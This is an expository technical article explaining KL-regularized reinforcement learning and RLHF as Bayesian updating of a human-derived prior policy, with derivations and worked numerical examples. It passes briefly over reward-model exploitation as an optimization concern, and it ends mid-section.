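# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating of a human prior

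## Background on policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a model to earn higher rewards while keeping it close to a reference policy, usually one that the model learned by imitating people. It subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The method is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model to people's preferences. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty.

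Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the human-derived policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If this is more than a resemblance, anyone who trains a model with this penalty can ask how many observations it should take to outweigh human judgment, as a statistician would ask of any prior.

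### Policies and imitation

A policy assigns a probability to every option available in a given situation. In Lambert's simplest example, the situation is the temperature of a room, the options are turning the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule the thermostat follows. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every text it could produce.

The running example here is much smaller than a language model. Suppose a model has to pick one of three research directions, A, B and C. Experts who faced this choice picked A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. Those three numbers are a policy, and since it will serve as the reference policy it gets the symbol π0:

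π0(A) = 0.70, π0(B) = 0.25, π0(C) = 0.05

In a bandit problem, a model makes one choice and gets a score, and the choice does not affect what it faces next. RLHF usually has this structure, with a complete answer to a prompt counting as one choice.

A model acquires a policy like π0 by imitation. Its developers show it records of what people chose and adjust it so that those choices become more probable. With three options and plenty of records, the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies. If experts chose A in 700 of 1,000 decisions, the model picks A about 70% of the time. Language models learn from human text in essentially this way, one word or word fragment at a time.

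Imitation copies people's mistakes as faithfully as their knowledge. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) points out that models trained on internet text also absorb its falsehoods and biases. In the example, the experts may avoid C because they know something about it or because it is out of fashion. The frequencies are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 either way, so a model cannot infer the reason from them alone.

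### Rewards and outcomes

A reward is a number that scores a choice. Suppose somebody scored each of the experts' projects between 0 and 1 after it finished. The average rewards were 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, so the experts' favourite, A, did worst.

The expected reward of a policy is the average reward it would earn over many choices: multiply each option's reward by the probability of choosing it, and add. For the experts' policy that gives

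0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.31

A policy that always picks C has an expected reward of 0.9, and no policy can do better. Like this example, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) assumes a finite set of options, rewards between 0 and 1, and a known reference policy. However, its learner doesn't know the rewards at first and has to learn about them by trying options.

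That difference matters because the three averages in the example would also have been estimated from project outcomes. If the experts had started 100 projects in the proportions above, only five would have been in C. Suppose each project either succeeds or fails, and that C is no better than B, with an even chance of success. There would still be about a 19% chance that four or more of the five succeeded. The data are scarcest where the outcomes differ most from the experts' judgment, because the experts rarely chose those projects.

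### Why use both sources

Expert judgments are plentiful, since every paper, grant application and abandoned project records somebody's opinion about what was worth doing. Good judgment is scarcer, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as concentrated among very experienced researchers, most of whom know only a few specialised fields. New judgments also take time to collect. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs of ideas, and each prediction took a panel of five more than 45 minutes of combined work.

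The experts can be wrong. The same paper begins by observing that many AI research ideas look promising but fail when somebody carries them out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives a slightly more favorable assessment, that results are very hard to predict but researchers form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work. This is roughly how a prior works. The experts' 70% for A is informative, but results can still change it.

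Outcomes are direct evidence of whether an idea worked, rather than of what somebody expected, but they take months or years to arrive. They can also mislead, because a good direction can fail due to a bug or a poor one can do well on a benchmark by luck. Outcomes on any particular question are also scarce. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* extracts 11,488 comparisons between competing ideas from 724 public leaderboards, which is a lot of data for a field but only about 16 comparisons per leaderboard. Citation counts are far more abundant, and Tong and colleagues train models on them, but citations measure other researchers' attention, which is only indirect evidence of whether an idea worked.

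### Bayes' rule in odds form

Statistics has a standard way to combine an earlier opinion with new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of one possibility against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Under the experts' policy the odds of A against C are 0.70 to 0.05, or 14 to 1. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the rule for any two possibilities, which is the version that a choice among three needs:

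posterior odds of A to B = [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)] × prior odds of A to B

Here P(evidence | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true. The ratio in square brackets is the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under A and B has a Bayes factor of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking it looks.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives a medical example. About one person in 15,000 has Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue. Certain eye problems occur in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, so finding them multiplies the odds of Marfan's by 10. A wrist test, which is met by 90% of people with the syndrome and 10% of the general population, multiplies the odds by about 9 more. Together the two findings raise the odds about ninetyfold, but the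 patient still has only about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the findings are independent given whether the patient has the syndrome, because if they shared another cause, the same evidence would be counted twice.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. In the medical example:

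- prior log-odds: ln(1/14,999) ≈ −9.6 nats
- eye problems: ln 10 ≈ +2.3 nats
- wrist test: ln 9 ≈ +2.2 nats
- posterior log-odds: about −5.1 nats, or odds of roughly 6 to 1,000

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of this log-odds form, recommends it because a given piece of evidence always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the reader believed beforehand. The same evidence changes a probability a lot near 50% but very little near 99%.

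The experts prefer A to C by ln 14, or about 2.6 nats, but prefer A to B by only about 1.0 nat. If the experts' policy is the prior, these figures measure how much evidence would make the two options in each pair equally probable. Neither these figures nor Bayes' rule determines how many nats of evidence correspond to the difference between a reward of 0.9 and a reward of 0.2, because a reward is not the probability of an observation.

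No finite amount of evidence can move a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, as Arbital notes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the experts had never picked C and the model had copied them perfectly, the model would give C a probability of 0, and no record of success in C could raise it.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence uses the same logarithms to compare two whole policies. For a new policy π and a reference policy π0 it is

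KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / π0(x)]

where the sum runs over all the options x. In words: for each option, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes it, then average those logarithms using the new policy's probabilities. The result is in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, a reference policy picks option X 90% of the time and option Y 10%, and a new policy picks each half the time. X is less probable under the new policy and contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.29, while Y is five times as probable and contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.80. The divergence is the sum, about 0.51 nats.

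The divergence of a policy that always picks one option depends on how probable that option was under the reference. Always picking X, which the experts mostly believed, gives a divergence of only 0.11 nats, while always picking Y, which they mostly rejected, gives 2.30, about twenty times as much. If the reference gave Y a probability of zero, any chance of picking Y would make the divergence infinite, just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero under Bayes' rule.

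This quantity depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it the "KL distance". In the example, making the even split the reference and the 90–10 policy the new one lowers it from 0.51 to 0.37 nats. The usual penalty in RLHF puts the new policy first, as in the formula above.

### The objective

The quantity that KL-regularized reinforcement learning tries to maximize combines these pieces:

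J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

E[r] is the expected reward of the new policy π, and maximizing it pushes π towards whatever has scored well. KL(π‖π0) is the divergence of π from the reference policy π0, and subtracting it pushes π back towards what people would have chosen. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls β a price on movement away from the reference, since it is the amount of expected reward that a policy must gain to justify one nat of divergence.

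The objective predates its use in language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. An early version for language models, from 2017, was called "conservative fine-tuning".

Here is how three candidate policies for the research example score at different values of β.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π0 (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.04 |
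|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the experts | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pick each direction a third of the time | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Always pick C | 0.90 | 3.00 | −2.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

At β = 1, copying the experts scores highest by a wide margin, even though their favourite direction did worst. At β = 0.1, the order is reversed. Copying the experts and always picking C score the same at a β of about 0.2, where C's extra 0.59 of reward equals the penalty on 3.00 nats. None of the three policies is the best available at any of these values, since a policy can mix the directions in any proportions.

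The values of β in the table are realistic. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) includes a training run at β = 1 as a stress test, and gives 0.04 as a common setting when a program can check the model's answers. But a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. If we scored the projects from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, β would have to be 100 times larger to leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

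At β = 0 the reference policy drops out, leaving only expected reward. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring option. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. When several options tie for the highest reward, a policy that always gives the same one scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability across all of them.

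Some developers accept that risk. Dymetman cites recent work that drops the penalty for models that write out long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that it restricts them unnecessarily. That argument is most convincing when a program can verify the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when the reward is a model's prediction of what people would prefer, training without the penalty can settle on a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in those predictions. Rewards for research are probably closer to this second case, because a project can score well on a benchmark or collect citations for reasons that have little to do with whether it was a good idea.

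## Why the best KL-regularized policy is a posterior

At every positive value of β, one policy scores higher than any other, and it has a simple formula:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

We get the target distribution π* by multiplying each option's probability under the reference policy π0 by exp(reward/β), then dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is called an exponential tilt of π0. Bayes' rule has the same form, since it also multiplies each possibility's prior probability by a factor and then rescales.

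### Deriving the target distribution

The proof only rearranges the objective. Written as sums over the options, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) × r(x) − β × Σ π(x) × ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

The reward r(x) equals β × ln exp(r(x)/β), because the logarithm undoes the exponential. Writing it that way turns the first sum into an average of logarithms like the second, and the two combine:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / (π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β))]

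This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. However, that expression is not a policy, because its values add up to Z instead of 1. By the definition of π*, it equals Z × π*(x), so

J(π) = −β × Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / (Z × π*(x))]

Z is the same for every option and the probabilities π(x) add up to 1, so ln Z can come out of the sum:

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative for every other policy. So π* is the only maximizer, and the highest score is β × ln Z.

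The last step relies on the KL divergence being positive for any two different distributions. This follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(x)/π(x) and averaging over π shows that −KL(π‖π*) is at most zero, and equals zero only if the two policies agree everywhere.

Fan (2026) derives the same formula with calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, shows that r(x) − β × ln[π*(x)/π0(x)] must be the same for every option. If it were higher for one option than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Fan calls π* a Gibbs posterior, the statistical term for an update in which an exponentiated reward or loss replaces the likelihood.

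The proof needs a positive β and a finite Z, which is guaranteed if rewards have an upper limit. It also assumes that π can be any distribution over the options that π0 allows, but a neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

### Updating the experts' policy

Here is the whole calculation for the three research directions at β = 0.5.

| Direction | π0 | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | π* |
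|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.044 | 0.515 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.335 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.302 | 0.149 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.026. C becomes about three times as probable as before, but A is still the most probable. At β = 0.1, the same rewards give probabilities of 0.012, 0.083 and 0.906, making C by far the most probable.

At β = 0.1, always picking C scores 0.600 and π* scores 0.610. The identity gives this difference as β times the divergence of "always C" from π*, which is 0.1 × 0.099 nats, or 0.0099. A policy can therefore differ visibly from π* and still score almost as well.

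The update is easier to follow in log-odds. For any two options x and y, Z cancels:

ln[π*(x)/π*(y)] = ln[π0(x)/π0(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

The posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. β therefore sets how much a unit of reward changes the log-odds, which Bayes' rule alone does not determine. C's reward is 0.7 higher than A's, which counts as 1.4 nats in C's favor at β = 0.5 and 7 nats at β = 0.1. The experts favor A over C by 2.64 nats. After the update, A is still ahead by 1.24 nats at β = 0.5 (odds of about 3.5 to 1), but C is ahead by 4.36 nats at β = 0.1 (about 78 to 1).

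At β = 0.5, no rewards between 0 and 1 could make C more probable than A. The largest possible reward difference is 1, which shifts the log-odds by 2 nats, and the experts' preference for A is stronger than that. Choosing β = 0.5 for this problem therefore rules out C overtaking A before any results are seen.

Multiplying the prior log-odds by β also converts the experts' preference into a reward. Their preference for A over C equals a reward difference of 1.32 at β = 0.5 and 0.26 at β = 0.1. The widely used tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) assumes a uniform prior because adding the logarithm of any other prior to the reward has the same effect as using that prior. Because of this equivalence, nobody can tell from π* alone how much of a preference came from the experts and how much from the outcomes.

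### Very large and very small β

The table shows the target distribution over a wider range of β, along with its expected reward, its divergence from the experts' policy and its score.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π0 (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.255 | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.0002 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.296 | 0.088 | 0.351 | 0.021 | 0.329 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.405 | 0.104 | 0.353 |
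| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.906 | 0.859 | 2.48 | 0.610 |
| 0.04 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 0.900 | 2.99 | 0.780 |

As β grows, a given difference in reward shifts the log-odds between two options by fewer nats, so π* approaches π0 and the best score approaches 0.31, the experts' own expected reward. As β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward option and the best score approaches 0.9. A is the most probable option under π* until β falls to about 0.29, B is the most probable between about 0.29 and 0.25, and C is the most probable below that. B leads in the middle range because it has a higher reward than A and more support from the experts than C.

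With any positive β, however small, options with equal rewards keep the odds that the prior gave them, because their reward difference is zero. At β = 0, options tied for the highest reward can share the probability in any proportions.

For large β, the gain in expected reward over π0 is roughly V/β, where V is the variance of the rewards under π0, and the divergence is roughly V/(2β²). The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a given increase in divergence raises expected reward most when the policy is still close to the experts'. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported a similar pattern in RLHF experiments, where expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues mention this pattern as something the Bayesian view had yet to explain. Training that moved through the optimal policies for large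 but falling β would produce it, so the formula may be part of the explanation. But a training run isn't guaranteed to pass through those policies.

### The objective as an evidence lower bound

So far π* only has the form of a posterior. To make it the result of Bayes' rule, there has to be some event to condition on. Levine introduces one, a yes-or-no variable O that equals 1 if a choice is "optimal", and defines its probability as

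P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. We can meet this requirement by subtracting the same number from every reward, which changes Z but not π*. In the example, subtracting 0.9 gives rewards of −0.7, −0.4 and 0. At β = 0.5, the probabilities that A, B and C count as optimal are then 0.247, 0.449 and 1. Applying Bayes' rule with the experts' policy as the prior gives 0.515, 0.335 and 0.149, the same as before.

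We can also sample from π* by drawing a direction from the experts' policy, accepting it with the probability just given, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. At β = 0.5 we accept about one draw in three, but at β = 0.1 we accept only one in 18, because the experts' policy keeps producing A's and we reject nearly all of them.

The overall survival rate, P(O = 1), is what statisticians call the evidence. With three options it is a short sum. With every possible text as an option, the sum is far too long to compute, and so is Z. Variational inference is a standard way around this problem: choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the one closest to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that KL-regularized reinforcement learning does this. They multiply and divide each term of the sum by π(x), which turns it into an average over π:

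ln P(O = 1) = ln Σ π(x) × [P(O = 1 | x) × π0(x)/π(x)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Therefore

ln P(O = 1) ≥ Σ π(x) × ln[P(O = 1 | x) × π0(x)/π(x)] = E[r]/β − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side is J(π)/β, using the shifted rewards, and is called an evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), so raising the bound brings π closer to the posterior. (The phrase "minimising this bound" in the paper should read "maximising this bound".) In the example at β = 0.5, ln P(O = 1) is −1.09 and the experts' policy gives a bound of −1.18. The difference of 0.09 nats is that policy's KL divergence from π*.

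This makes the algebra Bayesian, but O is an unusual event because nobody observes it. Instead, we assume that the choice was optimal, and the reward function defines the probability of O.

### From optimal control to language models

This mathematics began as a way to make planning faster. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov considered a system that moves at random between states. A controller can change the probabilities of the moves, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. The best probability for each move is proportional to its uncontrolled probability multiplied by exp(−future cost).

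This formula was attractive because it replaces a search over actions and makes the main equation of planning linear. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) used it to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard method. The paper also has a small example that readers can check with the formula for π*. Landing heads carries a penalty of 1, and biasing a fair coin adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. The best probability of heads is exp(−1)/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.27.

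The Bayesian connection was explicit by 2008. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov set the cost of each state to the negative log probability of an observation made there. With the KL cost added, exp(−future cost) was proportional to the probability of all the later observations, so solving the control problem also solved a statistical estimation problem. This holds only for some control problems, because control is the broader class. Ordinary reward maximization lacks this correspondence because it has no KL cost.

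Levine's tutorial brought together several related approaches, which had developed under other names, as "control as inference". *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes the tutorial as a key reference that continues Todorov's work. In neuroscience, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* repeats the derivation line by line, with a "default policy" in place of the uncontrolled system.

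Korbak and colleagues applied Levine's framework to language models, with the pretrained model as the prior. The algebra barely changed, but the prior took on a different meaning. Unlike the random drift of a physical system, a policy learned from experts' choices contains their judgment.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues conclude that adjusting a model to people's preferences involves two separate jobs, modelling and inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution the model should have, and inference means getting the model to produce samples from that distribution or something close to it.

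The exponential tilt is one modelling choice among several. For a strict rule, such as never cursing, Korbak and colleagues suggest multiplying π0 by a filter that is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest (the paper has the 1 and 0 reversed). Acceptable texts then keep their relative probabilities. A rule against direction A would leave B and C at 0.83 and 0.17, the experts' odds of 5 to 1. This target does not depend on how well B and C turned out.

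Several methods can reach this target. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to raise J. The filter described above needs no training, because it samples from π0 and discards some of the results. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, developers sample answers from the reference model and train a model to imitate them, with each answer weighted by exp(reward/β). Fan shows that this minimizes KL(π*‖π), whereas reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π‖π*). If the model can represent π* exactly, reinforcement learning and reward-weighted fine-tuning have the same optimum. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but the updates diverged when coverage was poor.

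The separation helps diagnose failures. If developers train the research model at β = 0.1 and it still picks A most of the time, inference has failed, and more training or a better algorithm might help. If it picks C 91% of the time, as intended, but C's high average came from a few lucky projects, then the target was wrong, and a better algorithm would only reach the wrong answer more reliably.

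Developers can also use targets to find behaviour they want to remove. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, reversed the sign of the reward, so that the target favours bad outputs that the current model is still fairly likely to produce. A second model learns to sample from this target, and training then makes the original model less likely to produce those samples. They tested the method on a small model, DistilGPT2, limiting answers to two tokens (words or word fragments) so that they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad outputs, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because it learns only from outputs the model produces and the bad ones had become rare. The new method kept reducing it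 while earning almost the same average reward.

The framework is less helpful for choosing β, which determines the choice between A and C in the example. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers limited guidance on such settings.

### Decisions over many steps

Pursuing a research direction usually involves a sequence of choices. A pilot study leads to a decision about whether to continue, and a result in one area makes other projects possible. The formula also applies to such sequences if we replace the immediate reward with a value that includes future rewards.

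Write s for the current situation, a for an action and s′ for the situation that follows. If the objective adds up the rewards and subtracts β times the KL divergence at every step, the best policy satisfies

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β × ln Σ π0(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The proof works backwards from the last step. There is no future there, so Q is the reward and the single-step result applies. The best achievable score is β × ln Z, which is V. At the step before, that score counts as part of the reward for getting there, so the single-step result applies again, and so on back to the start. Levine derives these equations for a uniform prior. Q and V are "soft" versions of the value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, because V gives most weight to the best action without ignoring the others, and it includes the penalty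 for departing from the prior later on.

Suppose that choosing B leads to a second choice between two follow-up projects, with rewards of 0 and 0.8, and that experts pick the better one only 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, this second choice is worth 0.57. That is much more than the 0.08 the experts would get from it on average, but less than 0.8, because the KL penalty for departing from their habits is about 0.23. Adding 0.57 to B's own reward gives a Q of 1.07, compared with 0.9 for C if C leads to no further choice. The policy for the first choice then puts about 96% on B and 4% on C, instead of the 8% and 91% it put on them without the follow-up.

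*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) applies the multi-step version to simulated control tasks, using a prior that comes from a planning algorithm instead of from people. The learned policy ignores the planner at one extreme of the KL coefficient and copies it at the other. With intermediate values, the policy learned faster and performed better than at either extreme, and it succeeded in some environments where it failed at the extremes.

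If each action always leads to the same next situation, π* is exactly the posterior over whole sequences, given that every step was optimal. This holds for a language model writing an answer, because choosing a word just adds it to the text. But if the next situation is partly random, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the random events as well as those of the actions. Levine shows that the next situation is then valued at β × ln E[exp(V(s′)/β)] instead of the average E[V(s′)], which makes a policy seek risk. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of leading to a situation worth 1 and a 90% chance of leading to nothing. Its average value is 0.1, but at β = 0.1 its value conditioned on success is 0.77, which is more than a guaranteed 0.7.

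Levine fixes this by holding the probabilities of the random events constant and letting only the policy change, which gives the equations above with their ordinary average. This is still variational inference, but the best policy can no longer match the posterior over sequences exactly, because that posterior also makes lucky outcomes of the random events more likely, which no policy can do. This case is the relevant one for research, where the same decision can lead to very different results.

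In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) sample from the posterior over sequences without training the underlying model, which is useful when developers can only reach the model through a company's interface. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, estimates how much reward each is likely to earn, and periodically drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it did better than prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to the model's parameters. The method treats the environment's responses as part of the prior, so when those responses are random, the posterior favours attempts that succeed through luck as well as those that succeed through good choices. That is acceptable in a simulator, where someone can run many attempts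 and keep one, but a research group usually gets a single attempt at each project.

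## What a reward must mean to count as evidence

Korbak and colleagues describe exp(r/β) as "evidence provided by the reward function". In Bayes' rule, evidence enters as a likelihood, which is the probability of some observation under each possibility. But any list of positive numbers can multiply a prior, so using exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood does not make it one. The target distribution is a posterior in more than form only if exp(r/β) is proportional to the probability of something a person could observe.

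### An event that nobody observes

The optimality variable O is an observation only by definition, because the reward function sets its probability, exp(r/β). We had to subtract the highest reward, 0.9, from every reward to keep that probability from exceeding 1.

Subtracting a larger number works equally well. At β = 0.5, C's probability of being optimal is 1 if we subtract 0.9 and 0.135 if we subtract 1.9. The posterior is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratios between the options' probabilities of being optimal. We therefore can't learn anything about research from the probability of O. Levine and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) both point out that we can leave O out and treat exp(r/β) as a plain weight, which also removes the restriction on rewards.

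If rewards have no upper limit, subtracting a constant from them cannot turn exp(r/β) into a probability. The tilt can still exist under a weaker condition. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) requires only that the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy be finite. Suppose the reference policy picks an option with reward 1 half the time, reward 2 a quarter of the time, reward 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. At β = 2 the average is finite, so there is a target distribution. At β = 1 each step up in reward halves the prior probability but multiplies the weight by 2.72, so the average is infinite. A policy could then keep raising its score by moving to rarer options with higher rewards. In this example, the average is finite only when β is above about 1.44. This condition could matter for rewards with no natural ceiling, such as citation counts.

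The word "optimal" is also misleading. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* warns that the posterior given O = 1 is generally not closely related to the probability that an option is the best one.

### Conditioning on real success

Now suppose that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are the probabilities that a project in A, B or C succeeds. Success is a real event, so we don't have to invent one to condition on. If experts start 100 projects in their usual proportions, on average 14 projects in A succeed, 12.5 in B and 4.5 in C. Of these 31 successes, about 45% are in A, 40% in B and 15% in C.

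Those three percentages are the exact Bayesian posterior given one success. They differ greatly from the exponential tilt at β = 0.1, which put 1% on A, 8% on B and 91% on C. Both calculations start from the experts' policy, but conditioning multiplies it by the success probability p, while the tilt multiplies it by exp(p/β). A success is 4.5 times as probable in C as in A, so observing one raises the log odds of C over A by ln 4.5, or about 1.5 nats. The tilt raises them by 7 nats.

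The two calculations agree only if r/β equals ln p, up to a constant shared by all options. At β = 1, the reward therefore has to be the logarithm of the success probability, which is −1.61 for A, −0.69 for B and −0.11 for C. If the rewards are plain probabilities instead, no single β works, because matching the posterior odds between A and B takes a β of about 0.33, while matching those between B and C takes about 0.68.

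When the reward is the logarithm of a success probability p, values of β other than 1 also have a meaning. The tilt multiplies the prior by p^(1/β), which is the probability of 1/β independent successes in a row when 1/β is a whole number.

| Update of the experts' policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One success (reward ln p, β = 1) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Two successes (reward ln p, β = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
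| Five successes (reward ln p, β = 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Tilt by the probability itself (reward p, β = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Developers condition on success whenever they collect a model's attempts at a task, keep the ones that worked and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the options' success probabilities divided by the square of their average. In the research example, the success rate rises from 0.31 to 0.42, a gain of 36%. The relative gain also equals how far the policy has moved, measured by the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead of the KL divergence. Developers can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old policy with the new one, without running new trials.

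Exact conditioning can never lower the success rate, but it may hardly raise it. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 49.5% and 50.5%. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always picking the better option. With enough data, anyone could tell which option is better, but the posterior only gives the probability that each option produced a particular success.

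A genuine likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the research example, the tilt at β = 0.1 has an expected success rate of 0.86, about twice that of the posterior given one success. Somebody who wants projects to succeed has good reason to prefer the tilt, but they can't justify the 7 nats by saying that a project succeeded.

### Rewards learned from preferences

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Developers typically fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

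P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The difference between two outputs' rewards is thus the log-odds that the first beats the second in a comparison. These log-odds are already in nats, but they are not log probabilities, so exp(r) is still not a likelihood.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a corrected reward from the probability that an answer is "good", meaning that people would prefer it to a fixed reference answer. The logarithm of that probability is ln σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. If developers use this logarithm as the reward at β = 1, the target distribution is exactly the original model's distribution conditional on a good answer.

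The correction makes the most difference for answers that are already good. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw rewards, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10. With the corrected rewards, it multiplies them by 1.01, because the second answer is only about 1% more likely to be good. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. If they are right, the factor of 10 would mostly amplify the model's errors.

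Log probabilities also add up correctly when an answer has to be good in two ways. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two raw rewards for each answer add up to the same total, so training would not favor either answer. The corrected rewards favor the first by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of their probabilities of being both helpful and harmless. This assumes that the two judgments are independent for any given answer. A reward that combined a project's benchmark results with its citations would need the same assumption, which would probably be false because good benchmark results attract citations.

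Wang and colleagues tested the correction by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, using several strengths of the KL penalty. A separate model, not used in training, evaluated the answers. Training on corrected rewards produced better answers at every distance from the original model. With raw rewards, quality fell once the model had moved far enough away, a sign that it was exploiting errors in the reward. These results support using the correction, but they don't show that it worked because it made the update Bayesian. The correction also limits how much a model can gain from very high rewards, which would discourage such exploitation however the update is interpreted.

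### Updating with a loss

Statisticians often want to estimate something without modelling how all their data arose. The median of a population, for example, is the number with the smallest average absolute error, whatever shape the population has. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a likelihood for the data before it can say anything about the median. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, which reached its final form in 2016, argue that a loss function is enough. If θ is a possible value of the unknown quantity, their update is

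posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × loss(θ, data))

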